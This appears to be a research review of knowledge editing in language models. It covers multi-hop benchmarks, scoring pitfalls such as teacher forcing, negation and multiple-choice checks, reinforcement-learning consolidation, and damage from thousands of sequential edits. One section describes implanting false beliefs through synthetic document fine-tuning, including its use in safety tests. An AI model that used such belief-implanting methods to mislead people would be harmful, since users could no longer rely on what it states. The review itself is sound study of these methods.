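The other benchmark, *MQuAKE* (2023) by Zhong and colleagues, tests longer chains. Its questions combine two to four facts, according to *PokeMQA* (2023). *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives an example in which one edit makes Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and another makes Taloga the capital of India. The edited model should then answer that the capital of Pearlman's country is Taloga.

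When GPT-J was edited to reflect real-world changes, every method except fine-tuning was nearly perfect on the edited facts, but accuracy on the chained questions fell well below the unedited model's. Accuracy on these questions improved substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning and got worse as the number of simultaneous edits rose.

The Pearlman example also shows how edits can invalidate each other's lists. A developer who made only the citizenship edit would correctly expect the answer "New Delhi", but the second edit makes that answer wrong. *DeepEdit* (2024) found the same problem in a widely used set of 3,000 MQuAKE questions, where edits belonging to other questions made 998 of the expected answers wrong. Some methods that appeared to fail on this set may therefore have given answers that followed correctly from all the edits together.

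### Stating what stays fixed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, think these lists go wrong because nobody has specified which beliefs to hold fixed during an edit. They call those beliefs the deduction anchor. The editing boundary is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. Write K for what the model knew before, E for the edit, A for the anchor, and B(…) for everything that follows from a set of statements. An edit then has two steps:

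1. Remove from K every statement that contradicts something in B(A ∪ E). Call what is left K⁻.
2. Add the edit and draw all the conclusions, so that the new knowledge is B(K⁻ ∪ E).

Suppose an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. The model also stores the facts that the tower is in France and that Tokyo is in Japan, which can't both remain true after the edit. If the anchor contains "Tokyo is in Japan", the edit implies that the tower is in Japan. If it contains "the Eiffel Tower is in France" instead, the edit implies that Tokyo is in France.

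Liu and colleagues prove that two defaults for avoiding the choice fail for any edit that contradicts existing knowledge and has consequences beyond its own wording. The first is an empty anchor. The edit contradicts neither belief on its own, so both survive and the result is inconsistent. The second default holds fixed every belief that doesn't contradict the edit by itself, which again keeps both. Liu and colleagues attribute the first to most existing work, including Mitchell and colleagues' definition of edit scope, and the second to RippleEdits.

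In formal logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, but a language model can't give two incompatible answers a high probability at once. Liu and colleagues therefore expected contradictory edits to make a model less certain. They tested this by telling models that one city was near another in a different country. The models became less certain which country the first city was in, and the effect seemed larger in models that reason better.

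They propose replacing the triple with a description of the event behind it. "Theresa May resigned, Boris Johnson won the Conservative leadership, and the Queen appointed him prime minister" establishes who came before Johnson and who leads the party, but not who is chancellor. For the benchmark, GPT-3.5 wrote an event description for each edit and five questions about it, including one that the description doesn't answer, where the right response is "I don't know".

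Liu and colleagues also built an editor that has the model write its own questions and answers about each event and then fine-tunes the model on them. With 100 edits, it scored 0.517 for factual consistency on answerable questions, compared with 0.322 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.356 for the unedited model. It was much worse at recognising unanswerable questions. It identified only 32% of them, and only about 30% of the questions it treated as unanswerable were. The boundary between answerable and unanswerable questions also depends on GPT-3.5's judgement, so the test includes any mistakes GPT-3.5 made.

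### Leaving the consequences to the model

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) gives a mathematical reason why an edit request can't determine the answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. An edit supplies only a short piece of text, such as "The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson". A question about the prime minister's birthplace doesn't occur in that text, so its probability under the editing data is zero. Infinitely many models therefore fit the data perfectly but answer the question differently.

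Which of these models an editor produces depends on the original weights, the layer it changes and even minor settings. One such setting is the learning rate MEMIT uses when it searches for a new hidden state. Developers had mostly copied its value from earlier code, but when Ye and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed more steps, MEMIT worked better than a version with three extra constraints meant to reduce overfitting.

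Ye and colleagues also think the field should test compositional rather than direct generalisation. In direct generalisation, the edit itself has to make the model correctly complete a sentence about the prime minister's birthplace. Compositional generalisation only requires the edit to supply the new fact, which the model combines with what it already knows when someone asks a question. They tested this by asking edited models two-step questions in ordinary chat format, without telling them to reason step by step. Another language model scored how well each answer used the new fact, and they converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

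| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

These results come from old editors applied to mostly newer models, and they are far better than the 1% in the artificial world. They suggest that some of the earlier failures came from weak models and from tests that didn't let the models reason. Supporters of general-purpose editing can fairly call this progress, since nobody had to list the dependent facts beforehand.

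It is less helpful to a developer who needs to predict what an edited model will answer. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of answers got full marks and 24.2% got zero, and the average doesn't show which questions will fail. In sentence-completion tests, the same edited model also ranked the new answer above the correct one on 67% of questions about other facts about the same subject. Ye and colleagues didn't repeat those tests in chat format, so the problem may be smaller there. They also made only one edit at a time.

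Even good answers can include claims that the edit doesn't imply. After a MEMIT edit moved Wanne-Eickel's railway station from Germany to Switzerland, Qwen3.5-9B correctly gave Switzerland's official languages, but it also placed the station in Aargau, one of many cantons consistent with the edit. When another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil, the model described it as a Tamil epic poem.

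### Two edits and their dependents

How much of this matters depends on which fact is edited. Suppose a company renames a function in its software from `get_user` to `fetch_user` and edits its coding assistant to use the new name. The table compares this edit's consequences with those of the prime minister edit, as they stood on the day Johnson took office.

| Kind of answer | Renamed function | Change of prime minister |
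|---|---|---|
| Should change | Every call, import and test that uses the old name | The prime minister's birthplace, spouse, age and predecessor |
| Should stay the same | What the function does, what inputs it takes, and its name in older versions | Who was prime minister in 2018, and who is the monarch |
| May change, but the edit doesn't imply it | The names of similar functions, such as `get_user_by_id` | The Conservative leader, the chancellor and the foreign secretary |
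| Nobody can list yet | Programs outside the company that call the function | Future policies, appointments and election dates |

A company can fully list the consequences of renaming a function if it controls all the code that calls it. A search finds nearly every use of the old name, and running the tests should expose many of those it misses, such as names that a program assembles while it runs. The company can also deduce what should follow from the rename, because by definition only the name changes. If the function belongs to a public library, the company can't complete the list, because strangers' programs may call the function too. But an outdated name usually stops a program with an error, so mistakes are at least easy to notice.

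The list of consequences for the prime minister edit has no natural end. Some can simply be looked up, but the cabinet depended on decisions that Johnson was still making, and his later policies depended on events that hadn't happened. If the model names the wrong chancellor, no error message appears. Only a restricted interface, such as the form that asks for heads of government, avoids the problems in all four rows.

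An open-ended list of consequences also makes test scores hard to interpret. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses a common kind of definition, which covers only questions that logically depend on the edited fact and questions that depend on unrelated knowledge. This leaves out the question of who leads the Conservatives, which fits neither category.

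Suppose a test suite has four questions whose answers clearly should change, four whose answers clearly shouldn't, and two disputed ones, about the Conservative leader and the chancellor. Two editors both get all eight clear questions right. Editor A also changes the disputed answers to the new office-holders, while editor B leaves them unchanged.

| Decision on the disputed questions | A: propagation | A: locality | B: propagation | B: locality |
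|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Out of scope | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

Editor A scores higher if the disputed questions are in scope, and B scores higher if they aren't, although neither edited model's answers change. A test suite can therefore score propagation and locality only after someone has set the scope. The company can set it for its function before anyone writes a test, but for the prime minister, the test's author has to decide question by question, and another author could reasonably decide differently.

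## Does an edited model hold the new fact or only repeat it?

An edited model that gives the new answer, "Boris Johnson", to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" may still fail to use the fact anywhere else. Some tests also give a model credit for an answer it would never have written by itself.

### Teacher forcing

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including what it has already written. Once it has written "Theresa", it will almost certainly continue with "May". With teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, whatever the model would have written. This is useful in training, but in a test it reveals part of the answer.

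Many editing papers score an edit by the share of tokens that match the target, so an edit that fails completely can still get 50%. Suppose the target is "Boris Johnson", with one token per name, and the model's first choice is "Theresa". The tester supplies "Boris" anyway, and almost any model will then predict "Johnson", so one of the two tokens matches.

Teacher forcing can raise a model's score substantially. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the new answers to 1,000 ZsRE questions. The model scored 45.74% with teacher forcing and 18.10% when it wrote its own answers.

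Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how much this and other testing habits had inflated published results in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three sets of ordinary trivia and search questions, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. They scored six editing methods on three models using two tests. The usual editing test gives the model the bare question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the right answer and counts matching tokens. In their more realistic test, an instruction comes before the question, the model writes an answer and stops by itself, and another language model judges the whole answer.

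With one edit at a time, average reliability on QAEdit fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 38.9% in the realistic one. It also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so little of the drop is due to QAEdit's harder questions.

Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the test separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and a Llama 3 model. The rows below add one change at a time. FT-M is a fine-tuning method.

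| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Remove teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge the meaning instead of matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

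Removing teacher forcing lowered scores by 8 to 38 points. Letting the model decide where to stop lowered them even more for every method except GRACE. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". GRACE lost most of its score when an instruction came before the question, presumably because the extra words moved the model's hidden state outside the stored radius.

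The test in the last row is fair for a chat assistant, whose users would see the extra text. It is too strict for a form that accepts only names from a list, because the form's code could discard everything after the first valid name.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits to each model, one after another. In the realistic test, reliability averaged 9.3% over all methods and models, and most of that came from FT-M, which averaged 40.5%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. FT-M did badly on unrelated questions, with locality between 0.4% and 20.4%. GRACE had perfect locality, but its reliability was at most 2.2%. A larger batch size helped MEMIT and hurt FT-M, but no setting got above 30% for 1,000 edits on Llama 3.

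### Does the edit survive the word "not"?

Even when tested without teacher forcing, an edited model could give the right answer for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues, in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which adding faint noise unrelated to gibbons to a photo of a panda makes a classifier call it a gibbon. They suspect that an edit can likewise link a name to a new answer without changing what the model has stored about the relation between them.

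For example, one CounterFact edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. If the model has learned the new fact, it should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it shouldn't do the same after "is not". Liu and colleagues tested this with nine locate-then-edit methods and four datasets, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also ran the reverse experiment, using the negated sentence as the edit. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct reproduced the edit's target exactly after editing with AlphaEdit, and lower scores are better in the two middle columns.

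| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Edit "is not", test "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% | 96.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% | 89.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% | 64.2% |

On CounterFact, an edit meant to teach the model that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English would usually make it say that it is.

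The design of these methods makes such failures likely. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal vectors at "Darrieux" can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore changes the layer's output at that token by the same amount in both prompts. Only the processing of later words can take "not" into account, and the editing method doesn't ensure that it does.

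Liu and colleagues claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their results on Wiki-Counterfact don't fit this claim. After a positive edit, Llama 3 gave the target on only 4.2% to 8.2% of negated prompts, depending on the method, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 2.2% to 14.8%. Weak edits don't fully explain these low rates, since Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the target on 77.5% of plain prompts and 6.2% of negated ones.

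Results on Wiki-Counterfact look worse on the looser measure that Meng and colleagues used for CounterFact, which only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers. After "is not", a model that holds the new fact should give the old answer, "French", a higher probability than the new one, "English". Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer the higher probability on 78.2% of negated prompts, although it rarely wrote that answer after "not".

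The larger problem is that Liu and colleagues don't report negation scores for the unedited models, which may ignore negation too. If unedited Llama 3 completed "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" 70% of the time, the edited model's 73.1% would mostly reflect a weakness it had before editing. Without that baseline, the experiment can't separate an existing weakness from a failure caused by editing. A good control would be to negate facts the model learned in training and count how often it still gives the familiar answer. The Wiki-Counterfact results suggest that these models can respond to "not" in at least some prompts.

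### Recognising the new fact

Asking a model to judge a statement avoids the problem with negation. Liu and colleagues gave edited models statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and asked for one word, "True" or "False". After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer on 93.4% of plain CounterFact prompts but called only 37.3% of the matching statements true. MEMIT left a smaller gap on Llama 3, where the rates were 98.2% and 64.6%. AlphaEdit narrowed the gap on Llama 3 further, with rates of 95.6% and 76.5%.

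These pairs of numbers aren't quite comparable, because the true-or-false score leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, while the score on plain prompts has no such correction. If a model called 20 of 100 statements true both times and another 30 true only after the edit, it would now accept half of them, but its score would be 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Leaving those statements out is a reasonable way to isolate what the edit changed. Not every method did worse on the true-or-false test. With an editor called EMMET, Qwen gave the target on 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts and called 74.1% of the statements true.

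Gu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead. For each edit, they showed the model its original answer and the new one and asked it to choose from memory. For example, the unedited model named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to John Russell Hind. They call it surface compliance when an edited model writes "John Russell Hind" but chooses "Aubert". The table shows their results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. RLEdit and UltraEdit are newer editors designed for long series of edits.

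| Method | With teacher forcing | Writing its own answer | Choosing the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.74% | 18.10% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16% | 78.00% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.60% | 72.50% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.88% | 58.50% | 37.3% |

After editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the model could write many of the new answers but didn't choose them on a multiple-choice test. Gu and colleagues write that both editors scored below the unedited model on that test, but their figures show both slightly above it. The difference is too small to matter. In a separate check, the unedited model's average score ranged from 38.4% to 51.3%, depending on the order of the options and whether "uncertain" was included.

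AlphaEdit is the exception. It scored about the same whether the model wrote the answer or chose it, which fits its fairly good true-or-false results on the same model. So surface compliance isn't inevitable when an editor changes weights directly.

But AlphaEdit's new facts were easy to override. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the original answer, the edited model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. Developers often want a model to follow supplied text, but here that could undo the edit. For example, a model with a search tool might find an article from 2018 and go back to naming May.

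Facts can also change more than once, as when Britain had three prime ministers in 2022. Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts, replaced them with false alternatives and then restored the first edits. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the answer from the latest edit 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. They attribute the drop to traces of earlier edits that conflict with later ones. Some of it may come from the number of edits, since they didn't test 3,000 edits to different facts for comparison.

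### Practising the new answer

If an edit teaches a model only to complete a prompt, more training might teach it to use the fact in its own answers. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, editing the model and then training it further to "consolidate" the edit.

The editing stage fine-tunes a few MLP layers. The training text is the model's own step-by-step reasoning about the question, with the final answer replaced by the new one. For each token, let r be its current probability divided by its probability before this edit. Training maximises the average of

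min(r, 1.6)

so once a token is 1.6 times as likely as before, there is no reward for pushing it further. This limits how much any single edit can change the model.

The consolidation stage uses reinforcement learning, which means that the model writes complete answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each edited question, it writes eight answers. Each gets a reward R of up to 1:

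R = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.05 × format + 0.15 × cleanliness + 0.1 × consistency

Each term is 0 or 1. The cleanliness term penalises extra text, and the consistency term requires the reasoning to agree with the answer. Training then favours answers whose reward is above the group average. If only one of the eight answers is right and all eight score the same on the other terms, the right answer's reward is 0.61 above the average and the others are 0.09 below it.

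Li and colleagues made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time, and used a realistic test based on Yang and colleagues' test. They also added consolidation to other editors.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.8% | 2.4% | 38.6% |
| Consolidation without an edit | 5.2% | 4.7% | 38.4% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 15.5% | 29.3% |
| FT-M with consolidation | 62.9% | 52.7% | 24.9% |
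| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| AlphaEdit with consolidation | 50.4% | 38.7% | 5.4% |
| EtCon | 73.5% | 63.1% | 30.2% |

AlphaEdit did far worse here than in Gu and colleagues' tests, perhaps because Li and colleagues applied each edit separately and asked the model to reason before answering.

Neither stage of EtCon works well alone. On CounterFact, reliability was 3.3% after the editing stage and 67.1% after both. A likely reason is that the consolidation stage uses reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes gives. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being right, a group of eight will include a right answer about 8% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would include one about 57% of the time, so even a weak edit could give consolidation many more correct answers to reinforce.

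The consolidation stage trains on the edited questions, so the reliability score partly reflects training on the test questions. Generalisation to paraphrases is better evidence, and the score of 63.1% is a large improvement. But the edited model still had trouble reasoning with the new facts. When Li and colleagues tested EtCon on MQuAKE, the model answered 54.1% of direct questions correctly and only 24.2% of two-step ones.

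Some of the edited model's answers showed that it still held the old fact. One edit changed the citizenship of the Portuguese football manager Fernando Santos to the United States. When Li and colleagues left out the consistency reward, the model reached Portugal in its reasoning, answered "United States of America" and then added a correction saying that he was Portuguese. Without the cleanliness reward, it listed both countries. The full reward discourages such answers, but it may only teach the model to leave the contradiction out of what it writes.

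Consolidation also takes much longer than most editing. The full procedure has 100 training steps and uses eight high-end graphics cards, and 15 steps took about an hour. That may be acceptable for a monthly update, but it would be slow for a single urgent correction.

### Training on synthetic documents

People usually learn about a new prime minister from news reports, interviews and passing mentions rather than from one repeated sentence. A model learns most of its facts from similarly varied text. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this by training the model on thousands of invented documents that treat the new fact as true.

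Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model holds facts implanted in this way. They look for three signs of belief: the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged and represents it internally as it represents other true statements. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually one at a time:

1. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences. This settles some questions that a bare triple leaves open.
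2. A language model planned and wrote varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then revised them.
3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on them. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions.

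For comparison, they put the fact in the prompt, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions, and they also edited the model with AlphaEdit.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For the cake example, they asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Synthetic documents and prompting both led the model to use such facts in tasks like these, but AlphaEdit mostly didn't, and it often implanted only one aspect of a fact. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because its designers built it for separate facts and Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits.

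Once the researchers challenged the models, those trained on documents usually kept to the implanted fact, while prompted models often gave it up. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in text that agreed with the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models trained on documents sometimes tried to persuade this opponent. In tests of the models' internal vectors, many facts from documents resembled genuine knowledge, while prompted facts looked different from it.

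How well a fact held depended on how plausible it was. Slocum and colleagues used four kinds:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
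- Blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance would divide the force by eight instead of four.

Edits that inserted blatant errors tended to fail. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. This pattern is reassuring for ordinary updates, because a change of prime minister is plausible and nothing in the model's older training text rules it out. But the results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because the unedited model already treated many of those false claims as believable.

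Training on documents can have side effects that standard tests don't detect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained copies of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per copy. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and invented names such as the Ondari River. The models could no longer tell real things from invented ones, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics had barely changed.

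This approach would also be expensive at scale. At 40,000 documents per fact, 1,000 updates would need 40 million documents.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid that drawback by training one model to treat any fact inside a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in the tag, and tested it on new facts. They counted an answer as a success only if it used the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time because it almost always said where the fact came from. The success rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. However, it was easier to talk out of a fact than models trained on that fact alone, and it did worse on events after its training data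 ended, where updates are needed most.

Sutradhar and Roger want to use such models in safety tests, where an answer containing "according to the provided facts" would spoil the test. A news or medical assistant, however, should usually give the source of its information.

### When a shallow edit is enough

A shallow edit is enough for the heads-of-government form. If the model answers "Boris Johnson" to the form's prompt, it doesn't matter what it would write after "The prime minister is not", because the form never uses that prompt. The developer's test prompts have to match the website's exactly, since adding an instruction broke most of GRACE's edits. The model also has to write its own answers in the tests.

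A narrow subject isn't enough if the model has to use the new fact. A coding assistant with a shallow edit might correctly say that a function is now called `fetch_user` but still write `get_user` in a program. AlphaEdit failed on this kind of task in Slocum and colleagues' study. Supporters of task-specific editing would therefore need to test the programs the assistant writes as well as its answers about function names.

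General-purpose editing needs deeper edits because users can ask for anything. Training on synthetic documents can produce them, at least for plausible facts, which is evidence against the view that changing a model's weights only ever teaches it to repeat a phrase. But deeper edits also affect more answers, so their consequences are harder to list. If a model uses the new cake temperature when it writes oven code and estimates repair budgets, a tester has to check those tasks too.

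The results support storing facts outside the model more than they first appear to. Prompted models used the facts in practical tasks about as readily as models trained on documents, and their main weakness was that they backed down when challenged. But the facts in those experiments were false, so a model that backed down was usually moving towards the truth. With a true update, the danger is that the model backs down when a user insists that Theresa May is still prime minister, though a retrieval system can at least answer with a dated source.

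## Does damage build up as edits accumulate?

A developer who keeps facts in a model's weights will rarely make just one edit, and damage too small to notice after a single edit could accumulate and ruin the model after ten thousand.

Whether edits are made in one batch or one at a time matters, as well as how many there are. MEMIT worked well when 10,000 facts were inserted into GPT-J in one batch. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) used it to insert 743 facts one at a time into a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, and reliability was zero. The two tests used different models and questions, but Thede and colleagues saw a similar contrast on Llama 2.

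### How updates interfere with each other

After T updates, an edited matrix is the original plus the sum of all the changes:

W_T = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

How far the matrix ends up from the original depends on whether the changes point the same way. Suppose each change has size u, and the average cosine similarity between any two of them is c. The total change then has size

u√(T + T(T − 1)c)

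| Separate updates | Unrelated directions (c = 0) | Slight overlap (c = 0.05) | Same direction (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2u | 3.8u | 10u |
| 200 | 14u | 47u | 200u |
| 5,000 | 71u | 1,120u | 5,000u |

If updates overlap slightly, the effect hardly matters over ten of them, but over 5,000 it makes the total change about 16 times as large as it would be without overlap. A method that looks safe in a short test can therefore fail in a longer one.

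Because keys overlap, part of every edit reaches other subjects, as the leakage formula shows, and can damage particular facts. Suppose 1,000 later edits each change the layer's output for the United Kingdom by 1% of a normal edit. Together they move the output by ten times a normal edit if they all push in the same direction, but by only about a third of one if their directions are unrelated. Either way, they can undo an earlier edit that made the model answer "Boris Johnson".

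Protection can also go out of date. AlphaEdit computes its protected directions once, from the unedited model. But an edit at layer 4 changes what the later layers receive, so the keys at layers 5 to 8 gradually move away from the sampled ones. If an editor changes only one layer, that layer's keys for a given sentence stay the same, because the model computes them before it reaches the edited matrix. In a small image-classification experiment, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the protected directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

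### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* named two patterns of damage in 2024. In gradual forgetting, a model loses a few facts or skills at a time, while in a collapse it stops giving sensible answers to almost anything.

Gradual changes could plausibly cause a sudden collapse because each layer rescales the hidden state it receives. Some growth in the MLP output does little harm while that output is fairly small, but once it is much larger than everything else in the hidden state, rescaling shrinks the other information to almost nothing.

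After ROME began to deteriorate within a few dozen edits, researchers tried to make each update smaller. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. RECT (Gu and colleagues, 2024) keeps only some entries of each weight change, and PRUNE (2025) limits the change along its strongest directions. AlphaEdit lasted longer, until around 5,000 edits in tests by Suresh and Hariharan.

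Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method and found several degrees of damage. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Method | Reliability | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
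| Fine-tuning | 46.8% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning, sequential | 3.6% | 68.8% | 19.4% | 6.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| UltraEdit | 20.0% | 69.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 80.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| CrispEdit, in rounds of 100 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

MEMIT damaged the model so badly that it scored no better than chance on MMLU's four-option questions. Sequential fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score by less than a point, but GSM8K fell from 73.5% to 6.5%. This second result is more worrying because a developer who checked only multiple-choice knowledge would have missed nearly all the damage.

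In one example of this damage, the edit's target answer misspelled a singer's voice type as "mezzo-srano". The model edited with CrispEdit reproduced the misspelling, the one edited with AlphaEdit wrote "mezzo-soprano", and the fine-tuned one kept repeating "-srano".

### Changing weights where the loss is flat

CrispEdit had the best combination of scores in that experiment. Its reference set, on which weight changes should barely affect the loss, was a sample of Wikipedia text. Write Δ for all the weight changes as one long vector and H for the curvature of the loss. If training has already brought the loss to a minimum, the increase in loss is approximately

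½ΔᵀHΔ

CrispEdit removes the high-curvature part of each training step and keeps the rest. A change of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 in a direction with curvature 0.01.

Developers don't usually train language models all the way to a minimum, so Ikram and colleagues replace the change in loss with a Bregman divergence, whose slope is zero at the starting point. For the usual language-model loss, it equals the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the edited model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. CrispEdit is therefore meant to preserve the model's old predictions on the reference text whether or not they were right, as locality requires.

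The curvature matrix is far too large to store. One edited matrix in Llama 3 has 14,336 columns and 4,096 rows, or about 59 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 3.4 quadrillion entries. CrispEdit approximates it with two smaller matrices, which have about 222 million entries together. One describes the keys that reach the layer, and the other describes how strongly the layer's outputs affect the model's predictions. The curvature of a direction is then roughly

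(how common the key direction is) × (how much the output direction matters)

A direction is safe to change if either factor is small enough. AlphaEdit checks only the first, so it allows fewer changes.

CrispEdit handles sequential editing by adding the statistics of each finished round to those of the reference text, so that later rounds avoid directions that earlier edits depend on. It computes the reference statistics only once, from the unedited model, so they can become outdated as edits change the model. Ikram and colleagues report that the model maintained its performance on earlier rounds.

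The results are encouraging, but with several qualifications. CrispEdit's 80.5% comes from making all 3,000 edits at once, so the 71.1% from 30 rounds is the relevant figure for accumulated damage. The GSM8K test had only 200 questions, so the apparent improvement from 73.5% to 76.0% amounts to five questions. The main comparison doesn't test neighbouring subjects, where damage usually appears first. CrispEdit also used settings chosen for each dataset, while the other methods used settings from a shared software package.

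Some edits also depended on how the question was worded. The reliability scores in the table come from questions that began with a short instruction to answer. On edits from WikiBigEdit, removing that instruction lowered CrispEdit's reliability from 77.0% to 28.4%, while AlphaEdit's stayed at about 73%. When CrispEdit was applied in rounds, its reliability fell from 66.7% to 40.8%.

### Can more edits make a model more stable?

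Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that UltraEdit and RLEdit share a step, which they call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the editor computes a gradient v, which shows how the layer's output affects the loss on the new answer. It keeps a running mean m and standard deviation σ over all the edits so far, and replaces v with

(v − m) / σ

The same step applies to the layer's inputs. UltraEdit then calculates a weight change with a penalty on its size, much as AlphaEdit does.

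Each gradient has a part common to all the edits and a part specific to one fact. Subtracting the mean helps because it removes the common part, which would push every update in the same direction, the worst case in the earlier table. The remaining parts are more likely to point in unrelated directions.

A running mean becomes more accurate as more edits arrive. After a batch of n edits with average gradient v̄, the new mean is

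m_new = m_old + (n / N)(v̄ − m_old)

where N is the number of edits so far, including the new batch. To test whether early edits help later ones, Ma and colleagues compared a full sequence of edits with a run that started halfway through. The later edits succeeded more often in the full sequence. So "more stable" here means that later edits work better, and the total damage to the model may still be growing.

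The paper's own editor, StableEdit, begins with a warm-up of 2,000 edits, or 20,000 in the longest runs. It also accounts for correlations between the gradient's entries instead of rescaling each entry separately. Warming up on unrelated medical facts changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average, so the warm-up edits don't need to resemble the later ones.

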